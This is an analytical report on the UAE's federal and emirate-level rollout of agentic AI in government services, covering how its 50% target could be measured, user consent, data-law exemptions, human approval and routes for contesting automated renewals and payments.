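On 25 November the Cabinet instructed all federal entities to connect their services to mira by deadlines it had approved, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Aletihad, in its Arabic headline, calls mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for the UAE government's services. Taken literally, "exclusive" would mean that ministries' own apps and websites eventually stop offering services, so people who prefer filling in a form might lose that option. It could also mean only that ministries may not build rival assistants.

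Before the announcement, Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told The National that each citizen could have a government concierge to renew a driving licence or change a healthcare programme. He suggested this could happen within a decade or sooner. mira's schedule is much faster. However, individual emirates issue driving licences in the UAE, so an emirate would have to connect its own system for Daley's licence example to work.

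### The shared platform and its 17 partners

An assistant like mira relies on agents, which federal bodies are to build and run on a platform called FedAI. The platform has a single secure entry point and lets these bodies share what they develop. For example, if the finance ministry builds an agent that checks invoices, another ministry could adapt it instead of paying for its own.

The Cabinet approved FedAI on 25 November. Two days later the government announced its first 17 partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud also work with Abu Dhabi, so federal and emirate agents may end up using some of the same technology despite belonging to separate programmes.

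The government also enlisted nine technology companies to help train more than 80,000 federal employees (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). The two groups may overlap. Partners and trained staff could make the conversion easier, but a ministry can have both and still process every application by hand.

### Dubai's accelerator and its 93 agents

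Dubai has its own programme, which is easy to confuse with the federal one because some of the same people lead both. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, who announced the 17 federal partners, is both a deputy prime minister of the UAE and the crown prince of Dubai. Nine days before that announcement, he approved a set of agents for Dubai's government.

The first part of Dubai's programme began on 5 October, when the Dubai Future Foundation launched an accelerator for services that the public uses. It will assess hundreds of cases across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The cases are presumably proposed uses of AI, and many may be rejected, so the number of cases is not the number of agents.

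The 93 agents approved on 18 November do internal work in human resources, finance and procurement. They operate inside the system that Dubai's departments share for managing money and staff. Saseendran reported that the government expects them to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year across 85 entities, saving over 812,000 working hours and 151 million dirhams ($41 million).

These projections imply that each task is very small. Dividing the hours by the tasks gives about 86 seconds saved per task, perhaps the time it takes to match an invoice to an order. If an employee works 1,800 hours a year, the total saving equals the work of about 450 people, or roughly five per entity. That is plausible for routine office work and would be useful, but it is much smaller than the figure of 34 million tasks suggests.

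The projected saving, about 186 dirhams per hour saved, also depends on how departments use the freed time. If the saving consists mainly of salaries, departments would achieve it only by employing fewer people or avoiding new hires. If employees use the hours for other work, the public may get a better service, but the salary bill stays the same.

Sheikh Hamdan also approved a "City AI Agent", which will coordinate procedures across Dubai's departments so that residents can deal with one assistant. It sounds like a Dubai version of mira. A new resident could need mira for a residence permit and the City AI Agent for Dubai's own services, unless the two governments connect them.

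### Why the emirates' services should not count

The May decision confirms that the target is federal. It calls for agentic systems in "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations", according to Dubai Media Office. Dubai's 93 agents, AutoGov, Mahboub and the Ajman renewals therefore do not count towards it.

A few cases are harder to count. If AutoGov renewed a national identity card, for example, an emirate's agent would be completing a federal service. The federal government could reasonably count that service if its own part of the process were also agentic. If federal employees still handled the application as before, the only change would be who filled in the form.

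mira could blur the line further. The plan to include "all UAE government services" might seem to cover the emirates, but the Cabinet's instruction to connect services applies to federal entities. If Ajman later added its trade licences, a total for services on mira would mix both levels. The government would have to report them separately for anyone to check the federal target.

### What the government has published about progress

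To calculate a percentage, the government needs a list of its services and operations and a rule for deciding when one counts as agentic. It probably has the list, since the first phase included a survey, but it does not appear to have published the totals. If each of the 50 entities at the June workshop had converted one service, that would be 50% of services if the government had 100 in total, but 5% if it had 1,000.

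The closest thing to a rule is a design guide that the project's national committee released in August. According to Emarat Al Youm, it is meant to move government towards services that understand customers, respond to their needs and complete requests on their behalf. A chatbot that only explains how to renew a passport would not meet that description. But the guide is about services for customers, so it is little help in judging a payroll system.

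The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November uses looser language than the prime minister's April description, which referred to autonomous execution and decision-making. The strategy aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures, Gulf News reported. An audit in which the tax agent checks the data and an auditor does the rest would probably count as supported, but it would not meet the April description. The government could therefore get much closer to 50% by choosing the looser meaning, without changing how any agent works.

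The strategy also sets targets for speed and quality. The government aims to cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least half, and to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%. Perhaps the second target means 90% fewer errors, since a department that already gets 95 of every 100 decisions right can't get 90% more of them right. Its errors would then fall from five in 100 to one in 200.

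Al Gergawi had presented different figures in May, when the strategy track aimed to make complex decisions ten times as fast and improve their accuracy by 100%. Halving the time, by comparison, would only double the speed. The two sets of figures may apply to different kinds of work, but outsiders can't check either set without starting values.

Interim targets would also help. The ministerial council in charge discussed the project's timeframe and stages on 1 July, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026), but the government does not seem to have published a percentage it expects to reach by an interim date, such as the end of 2026.

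Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, told The National that it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. This figure may overstate how extensive automation is, because a "decision" could be as small as sorting a document and the company sells the technology. It also can't be used to measure progress as a share of all government decisions, because nobody has published the total.

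Individual federal bodies can publish results. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026) reports that the ministry's call centre, which uses generative AI, resolved 97.11% of enquiries at the first contact in the first half of 2026 and answered in eight seconds on average. These figures cover the whole call centre, so they don't show how much the AI did by itself, but they are more useful to a caller than the number of agents a ministry has bought.

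### How the counting method changes the result

As an invented example, suppose a government has 100 services and handles a million transactions a year. Ten services, such as permit and passport renewals, account for 800,000 of them, and the other 90 share the remaining 200,000 equally.

| What the government converts | Share of services | Share of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| The ten busiest services | 10% | 80% |
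| Fifty of the 90 less-used services | 50% | About 11% |
| The ten busiest, but customers use the agent for only a quarter of transactions | 10% | 20% |

In the first case, the government is far from its target if it counts services and well past it if it counts transactions, and most people would notice the change. In the second case, the government meets a target of half its services, but almost nine out of ten transactions are handled as before.

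The third case matters because offering an agent doesn't mean people use it. TAMM's AI assistant, for example, offered nearly 10% of the app's services, but AI assisted with no more than about 1% of transactions.

A government can also change the percentage by changing its list of services. If 20 of 100 services use agents and the government merges the other 80 into 30, the share using agents rises from 20% to 40%, though no agents have been added. Merging services may be a good idea, as it probably was for Dubai's vehicle licensing, but the old and new percentages can't be compared. Using a fixed list from April 2026 and noting later mergers separately would keep the percentages comparable.

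Counting transactions also has a weakness, because a ministry could reach 50% by automating address changes while leaving untouched a slow, difficult but little-used procedure for disabled applicants. Internal operations are even harder to count, since paying one supplier can be counted as one operation or a dozen small ones. It would make sense to publish both counts for public services and a separate measure for internal work, such as the hours employees spend on it.

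The people whose performance is being measured may end up choosing how to measure it. Under the May framework, teams in each federal entity set targets and assessment indicators, and the April decision makes their leaders answerable for how quickly they adopt the new systems. One ministry could count services while another counts tasks, which would leave the Cabinet with 50 percentages that it can't simply average. If a central definition exists, the government hasn't published it.

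mira could make the choice of method decisive. Its planned completion at the end of 2027 comes almost four months before the earliest reading of the federal deadline. If every service that people can request through mira counts as agentic, the government could report nearly 100% for services on time. That total would include a passport renewal that mira completes in minutes as well as an application that it files in minutes and an official takes three weeks to decide.

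## What starts each service and where a person must approve

Of the three services in WAM's report, only AutoGov renews and pays without asking the user each time. The RTA's older Auto Renewal Subscription, which has probably closed, also did this, using fixed rules. Mahboub starts only when a driver sends a message, while Ajman's system writes to a business first but then needs a reply. In the table, "not published" means the operator has not made the point clear in its public descriptions of the service.

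| | AutoGov | Mahboub | Ajman's renewals | RTA subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the task | An approaching due date | A message from the driver | A notice before expiry, then the customer's reply | A start date that the owner chose, up to 90 days before expiry |
| User's consent | Standing | Each time | Each time, at "every main step" | Standing |
| Who authorises payment | The user, in advance; any spending limit is not published | The driver, during the chat | Not published | The owner, in advance, up to a chosen limit on fines |
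| Whether an official must approve | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| What happens when a condition fails | Not published | The driver has to fix the problem; what the agents do meanwhile is not published | The assistant directs the customer to renew an expired lease; other cases are not published | Not published |

A service with standing consent can run without a request, whether or not it uses AI. That is why the RTA's subscription could renew a registration unprompted in 2018, while Mahboub still can't do so.

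Even AutoGov needs the user to switch it on before it can act alone. Ajman's renewals are a borderline case. The licence expires if a shopkeeper ignores the government's notice, but one who taps the link in it might feel that they never asked for anything, since the government wrote first.

### The mistakes that each approval can catch

The table's row on official approval has the least information. Announcements tend to describe what the customer does and leave out what happens inside the department, so a reader can easily assume that no official is involved in a service that requires no forms.

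The user's consent settles whether they want the renewal and will pay for it, while official approval settles whether they are entitled to it. A driver might sell a car privately and forget that AutoGov is on, and the registration might fall due before the records show the new owner. An official reviewing the case would see an insured car that had passed its test and would approve the renewal, so only the driver would know to stop it. But if an inspector mistakenly records a pass for a car with worn brakes, the driver will probably confirm the renewal without questioning it, and an official who reads the full inspection report is more likely to notice the mistake.

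A service can keep one of these approvals and drop the other because different people have the power to give them. A driver can agree to pay but can't declare their own car roadworthy. An official can confirm that a tailor meets every condition for a licence, but whether to renew it is the tailor's decision.

Government services in the UAE differ in whose agreement they require. In Ajman, the municipality cancels a contract once both parties agree, and no employee reviews the cancellation. The Federal Tax Authority has to issue a tax assessment, but the company doesn't have to agree to it. In Abu Dhabi's food import pilot, the importer applies and an official makes the final decision.

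Officials can decide the conditions for a service without approving each case. A licensing authority can decide once that valid insurance, a passed inspection and paid fines are enough, and then let software apply that decision to every car. This is much like standing consent, but given by the government. It suits renewals, where the conditions are few and already on record, much better than disputed fines, where somebody has to weigh the driver's explanation.

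### Contracts that no person confirms

A purchase made by an automated system often binds the user. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree Law of 2021 on Electronic Transactions and Trust Services* (2021) gives legal force to contracts between automated systems, even if no person takes part at the time. It also covers contracts between a person and an automated system, provided the person knows, or ought to know, that the system will act automatically.

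The law describes such a system as one that works automatically and independently, wholly or partly, without a person intervening when it operates. AutoGov fits that description, and so does even the simplest direct debit program, because the law does not distinguish between AI and fixed rules.

Suppose AutoGov renews a driver's car insurance for 2,400 dirhams, up from 1,600 the year before. The driver can't get out of the contract merely because nobody clicked a button, but they could argue that their consent never covered a 50% increase. That argument would depend on the wording they accepted when they switched AutoGov on, which DGE has not published.

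Under Article 12, a message counts as a person's own if it came from a system programmed "by or on behalf of" that person to work automatically. DGE programmed AutoGov, but the driver chose the settings, so a court could reasonably treat its messages to an insurer as the driver's. The article makes an exception where the recipient knew, or should have known, that a technical failure had introduced an error during transmission. This exception might cover a garbled price, but it would not cover a poor choice of policy that was transmitted correctly.

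A licence is a government permission and not a contract, so the rules on automated contracts don't determine how a department may grant one. Article 28 allows federal and local authorities to issue licences, decisions and approvals as electronic records, with the same legal effect as on paper, and to collect fees electronically. It also lets people use a digital identity such as UAE PASS instead of appearing in person, if the identity is secure enough for the service. These provisions cover the form of a decision. Whether software may make the decision alone presumably depends on the rules for the particular licence, such as the traffic rules for a car or Ajman's licensing rules for a shop.

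### The right to object, and who is exempt

The federal law on personal data, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), is more protective. It took effect in January 2022. Article 18 gives people the right to object to decisions that result from automated processing, particularly decisions that affect them legally or harm them, such as the refusal of a licence. The definition of automated processing includes systems with limited human supervision, so an organisation can't avoid the article by having an employee glance at the results.

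People can't object if they agreed to the automated processing in a contract, if another law requires it, or if they consented to it beforehand. The consent exception would matter most for a service like AutoGov, because a user who gives standing consent would lose the right to object to later decisions.

On a plain reading of the same article, someone who consented in advance to an automated decision could still have an employee review it, which would probably be almost as useful as being able to object. The article requires an organisation to involve a person in the review if the individual asks, and it doesn't restrict this to people who can still object. The employee might reach the same result.

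Consent must also be specific and clear, the organisation must be able to prove it, and the person must be able to withdraw it easily. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

All of this would suit AutoGov well, but Article 2 exempts government data and "governmental entities which control or process Personal Data". The exemption isn't limited to federal bodies, and DGE, the RTA and Ajman DED are all government bodies, so the law almost certainly gives users no right to make any of them review a renewal.

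The law also protects only natural persons (human beings), while many trade licences, which Ajman's service renews, belong to companies. Even if the exemption were removed, a company would have no rights under Article 18, though its owners would have rights over data about themselves.

The exemption does not automatically cover businesses that take part in a renewal. A private insurer must follow the law unless it belongs to a free zone with its own data rules. State ownership alone does not exempt a company, because the law's definition of an establishment includes companies owned by a federal or local government. It is less clear whether the law applies when a company handles records on a department's behalf, because those records may be "government data", which the law does not define.

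A driver in Abu Dhabi could therefore deal with three organisations in a single renewal but be able to demand a human review from only one of them, the insurer. Other laws may still bind the other two. The data law leaves health and banking data to separate laws where those exist, and emirates can make rules for their own departments.

### What officials have promised about human oversight

Since the data law exempts government bodies, residents must rely on other rules and on what officials promise. The federal promises of 2026 differ on how independently AI will act. When the prime minister announced the 50% target in April, he described AI that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention", according to the Dubai Media Office. In the same statement he called AI a partner that would "support decisions", which sounds more like an adviser. The August slogan, that humans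 lead and AI enables, also puts people in charge.

The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) says the federal model reduces human oversight of complex tasks but keeps people in control of "consequential decisions". That would reconcile the two sets of statements, because agents would complete the routine work and people would decide anything serious.

It is hard to decide what counts as consequential. Renewing a tailor's licence is a minor matter for a department that handles thousands of renewals, but a wrong refusal could stop the tailor from trading. The department could reasonably let software approve a renewal that meets every condition and require an employee to approve any refusal. A wrong approval can also do harm, such as putting an unsafe car on the road. The customer has no reason to complain about it, so the department would need to find those mistakes through its own checks.

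Khalil reported that in October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, revealed an "agents' control tower" that tracks the decisions of AI systems. Al Olama presented it as part of an approach that expands the government's use of agents while protecting people and keeping high governance standards.

The name suggests air traffic control, where a controller clears each plane before it lands. If a team monitors decisions only after they are made, its job is different. It could usefully notice that an agent had rejected 300 renewals in an hour and shut the agent down, but it would probably miss one driver who paid the wrong fine. Such monitoring also isn't official approval, because a transaction can take effect before anybody looks at it.

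The control tower is a federal project, but the three services in WAM's report belong to emirates. In Abu Dhabi, Lootah told Yovchev that each use of AI involves explicit decisions about where AI supports a professional and "where the human retains full authority". His examples were doctors who use AI to review a patient's information and municipal teams that receive alerts from road cameras. In both cases a person acts on what the AI finds. With AutoGov, the software acts and the person may find out later, so the examples are little help in working out who supervises a renewal.

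Dubai's RTA has promised to use agents under approved governance rules and the supervision of specialised teams. It has also said that officials make the decision on its no-objection certificates. Ajman was still writing its operating rules two weeks after its first agentic renewal.

A customer can't learn from these statements whether an employee must approve a given renewal. *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* (Al Hammadi, 2026) cites two consultants at Deloitte Middle East on what more detailed rules would contain. Mike Horseman said governments should give an agent only as much independence as its task needs, and set clear rules on what it can do, when a person has to approve its actions and how it records its decisions. Shargil Ahmad said officials would remain accountable for how government operates.

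Deloitte has an interest in the subject, since it was at a DGE event at the time showing its own agents, which were built on Abu Dhabi's shared government platform, but the advice is sensible. For AutoGov, such a rule might let it pay a renewal fee at last year's price, require the driver's approval before paying any fine, and send a disputed inspection result to an employee.

Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) cites experts who warn that governance has to move from policy documents into operational controls. A policy might tell an agent not to spend too much, while an operational control would block any payment above 1,000 dirhams. The cap on fines in the RTA's subscription was such a control.

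### Contesting a wrong renewal or payment

To contest a result, a person first has to work out which organisation made the mistake. If AutoGov or Mahboub pays a fine that the driver believes is wrong, the driver disputes it with the authority that issued it. In Dubai, drivers can do this on the RTA's website, ideally before they pay.

A wrong payment may also involve a bank. The bank can confirm where the money went and may be able to return it, but it can't correct a car's registration. If the driver gets the renewal fee back from the bank without telling the licensing authority, the authority could treat the renewal as unpaid, so the driver needs to settle the matter with both.

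The authority that issued a licence has to deal with an unwanted renewal. In Ajman, business partners who disagreed about a renewal would have to ask DED to cancel it. They could also have to cancel a lease, which they could not do without the landlord.

The clearest formal route is for complaints against private companies. A driver who believes that an insurer misused personal data or refused a human review can complain to the UAE Data Office, the regulator named in the data law. Anyone who disagrees with the office's decision has 30 days to submit a written grievance to its director general, who then has 30 days to decide. They must complete this step before challenging the decision elsewhere. Because of the exemption, a driver can't expect the office to take up a complaint against DGE or the RTA in the same way.

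The Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority is another possibility, because the UAE Government gave it the power to decide complaints under the transactions law. But its work under that law is mainly licensing and inspecting companies that provide electronic signatures and similar services. It would be a natural place to complain about a forged signature, but someone trying to get a registration fee back is much less likely to succeed there.

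The remaining option is to complain to the government body. An AutoGov user can presumably contact TAMM's support staff, as with any other service in the app, but DGE's descriptions of AutoGov don't cover when users can get a refund or who decides. This matters because users may not notice a payment until weeks later.

To contest a payment made under standing consent, the user needs a record of what they agreed to, what the system found on the day and what it did next. Horseman told Al Hammadi that every action by an agent should be explainable and auditable. If only the department could read the audit trail, it could use the trail to investigate, but the user could not check the result. A copy in the app would let a driver see, for example, that AutoGov had renewed the insurance because the policy was about to lapse, and that the price had gone up by 800 dirhams.

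### Consent that people may forget

Ruba Al Hassan of DGE praised AutoGov for letting her forget about her car registration. The main objection to standing consent is that people can also forget they gave it, and then can hardly withdraw it when their circumstances change. They may have sold the car or found a cheaper insurer, or the card AutoGov charges may belong to a former spouse.

According to Rashid, Al Hassan replied that AutoGov is optional. This has some support in Article 28 of the UAE Government's transactions law, under which nothing in that law forces a person to use or accept electronic dealing. But the article also allows others to infer consent from a person's conduct, so someone who has let AutoGov renew their car registration for three years may find it hard to argue that they never agreed.

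The reply also answers only part of the objection, because making the service optional lets people decide whether to join, but the problem arises after they have joined. The data law's consent standards would help, particularly the requirement that withdrawal be easy, but they don't bind DGE.

Some simple design choices would deal with most of this. AutoGov could send a message a week before each payment, let the standing consent expire after two years, or ask again when a price rises by more than 10%. DGE hasn't published the settings, so AutoGov may already do one or more of these. But every extra message takes away some of the convenience that Al Hassan described.

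TAMM already requires user confirmation in another service. When someone reports a broken streetlight by sending a photo through the app, the responsible department can't close the request until that person confirms the repair (Stanciuc, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life*). A similar step after a renewal would let AutoGov act on time and still give the user a chance to catch mistakes. It would work only if the user could reverse the transaction, which is easier with an insurance policy than with a fine.

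### Privacy and health records

The privacy objection is strongest for healthcare, because AutoGov also handles routine medical appointments. Licensed health facilities in Abu Dhabi must join Malaffi, the emirate's system for sharing medical records, unless they are exempt. Rashid reports that Malaffi held 3.5 billion clinical records from more than 3,000 facilities by August 2025.

Facilities can share medical data through Malaffi without a patient's written consent. Patients can ask the provider that collected their records to limit the sharing. Rashid found it unclear whether patients can refuse AI analysis of their records but still let doctors use them for treatment. A patient with diabetes might reasonably want every hospital to see the diagnosis but not want software to predict which disease they will develop next.

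Officials reply that doctors remain in charge. Al Hassan said that AI gives the doctor a patient's history and risks, and that diagnosis and treatment are still the doctor's job "because the doctor can add context". Lootah said that AI supports doctors without replacing their clinical judgement. Their replies are reassuring about treatment, but the objection is about what happens to the records before a patient sees the doctor.

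The published rules that Rashid describes mostly allow sharing. The data law's general protections are unlikely to limit it, because the law exempts government bodies and health data that has its own legislation. A record that DGE uses could be exempt on both grounds. This doesn't show that AutoGov reads anyone's medical history. It could book a yearly check-up using only the date of the last one, which would better protect privacy.

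### One app that holds so much

TAMM holds residents' renewal dates, takes their payments and connects dozens of government entities. AutoGov couldn't work without much of this. But the more records a system brings together, the more a thief could learn from one stolen login, and the further one error could spread. If every department uses the same record, a wrong date of birth could block a licence, an insurance policy and a medical appointment.

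Lootah says a shared foundation makes AI safer. He told Yovchev that common data standards and government-controlled systems make responsible use of AI sustainable at this scale. If forty departments each keep their own copy of a person's address, each has a system to protect and could record the address incorrectly, and a correction in one system may never reach the others. A shared system needs better security, but the government can provide it in one place.

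That argument is about engineering, but part of the objection is about limits on use. The UAE Government's data law requires organisations to collect personal data for a specific purpose and forbids later uses incompatible with that purpose. The law applies this limit to an insurer, but not to a hypothetical government department that wants to use parking records to decide who gets a licence inspection. Officials may have internal rules against such uses, but the replies quoted here don't cite any. The Cabinet's policy of collecting data once and sharing it also depends on somebody deciding what each department may see.

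### Whether trust can replace rules

In Rashid's discussion of trust, Al Hassan pointed to the government's record of finishing projects and handling emergencies such as the pandemic. "We've proven time and time again that we can deliver on our promises," she said. Rashid also cites the 2026 Trust Barometer, a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted the government to do the right thing, compared with 53% in 28 other countries.

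The survey suggests that many residents will be willing to try AutoGov, but it is weaker evidence that they would be right to leave it unattended. Edelman asked about the government in general, and some people may answer cautiously in a country that restricts criticism of its rulers. A good record in building things also doesn't show that a government corrects individual mistakes well. To judge that, we would need to know how many payments were wrong and how quickly DGE returned the money.

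Stanciuc objects more broadly that Abu Dhabi's system works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. This goes too far if it applies to automatic renewals themselves, since people in democracies have used direct debits for decades. The objection is more convincing about speed, because Abu Dhabi's government can order departments to connect their records.

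The same authority makes the government that runs TAMM harder to hold accountable. Residents can't vote it out, and most are foreigners who need permission to live in the country, so they may hesitate to complain loudly. Published rules on refunds and human review would therefore matter more to them than to people who can pressure a government through elections.
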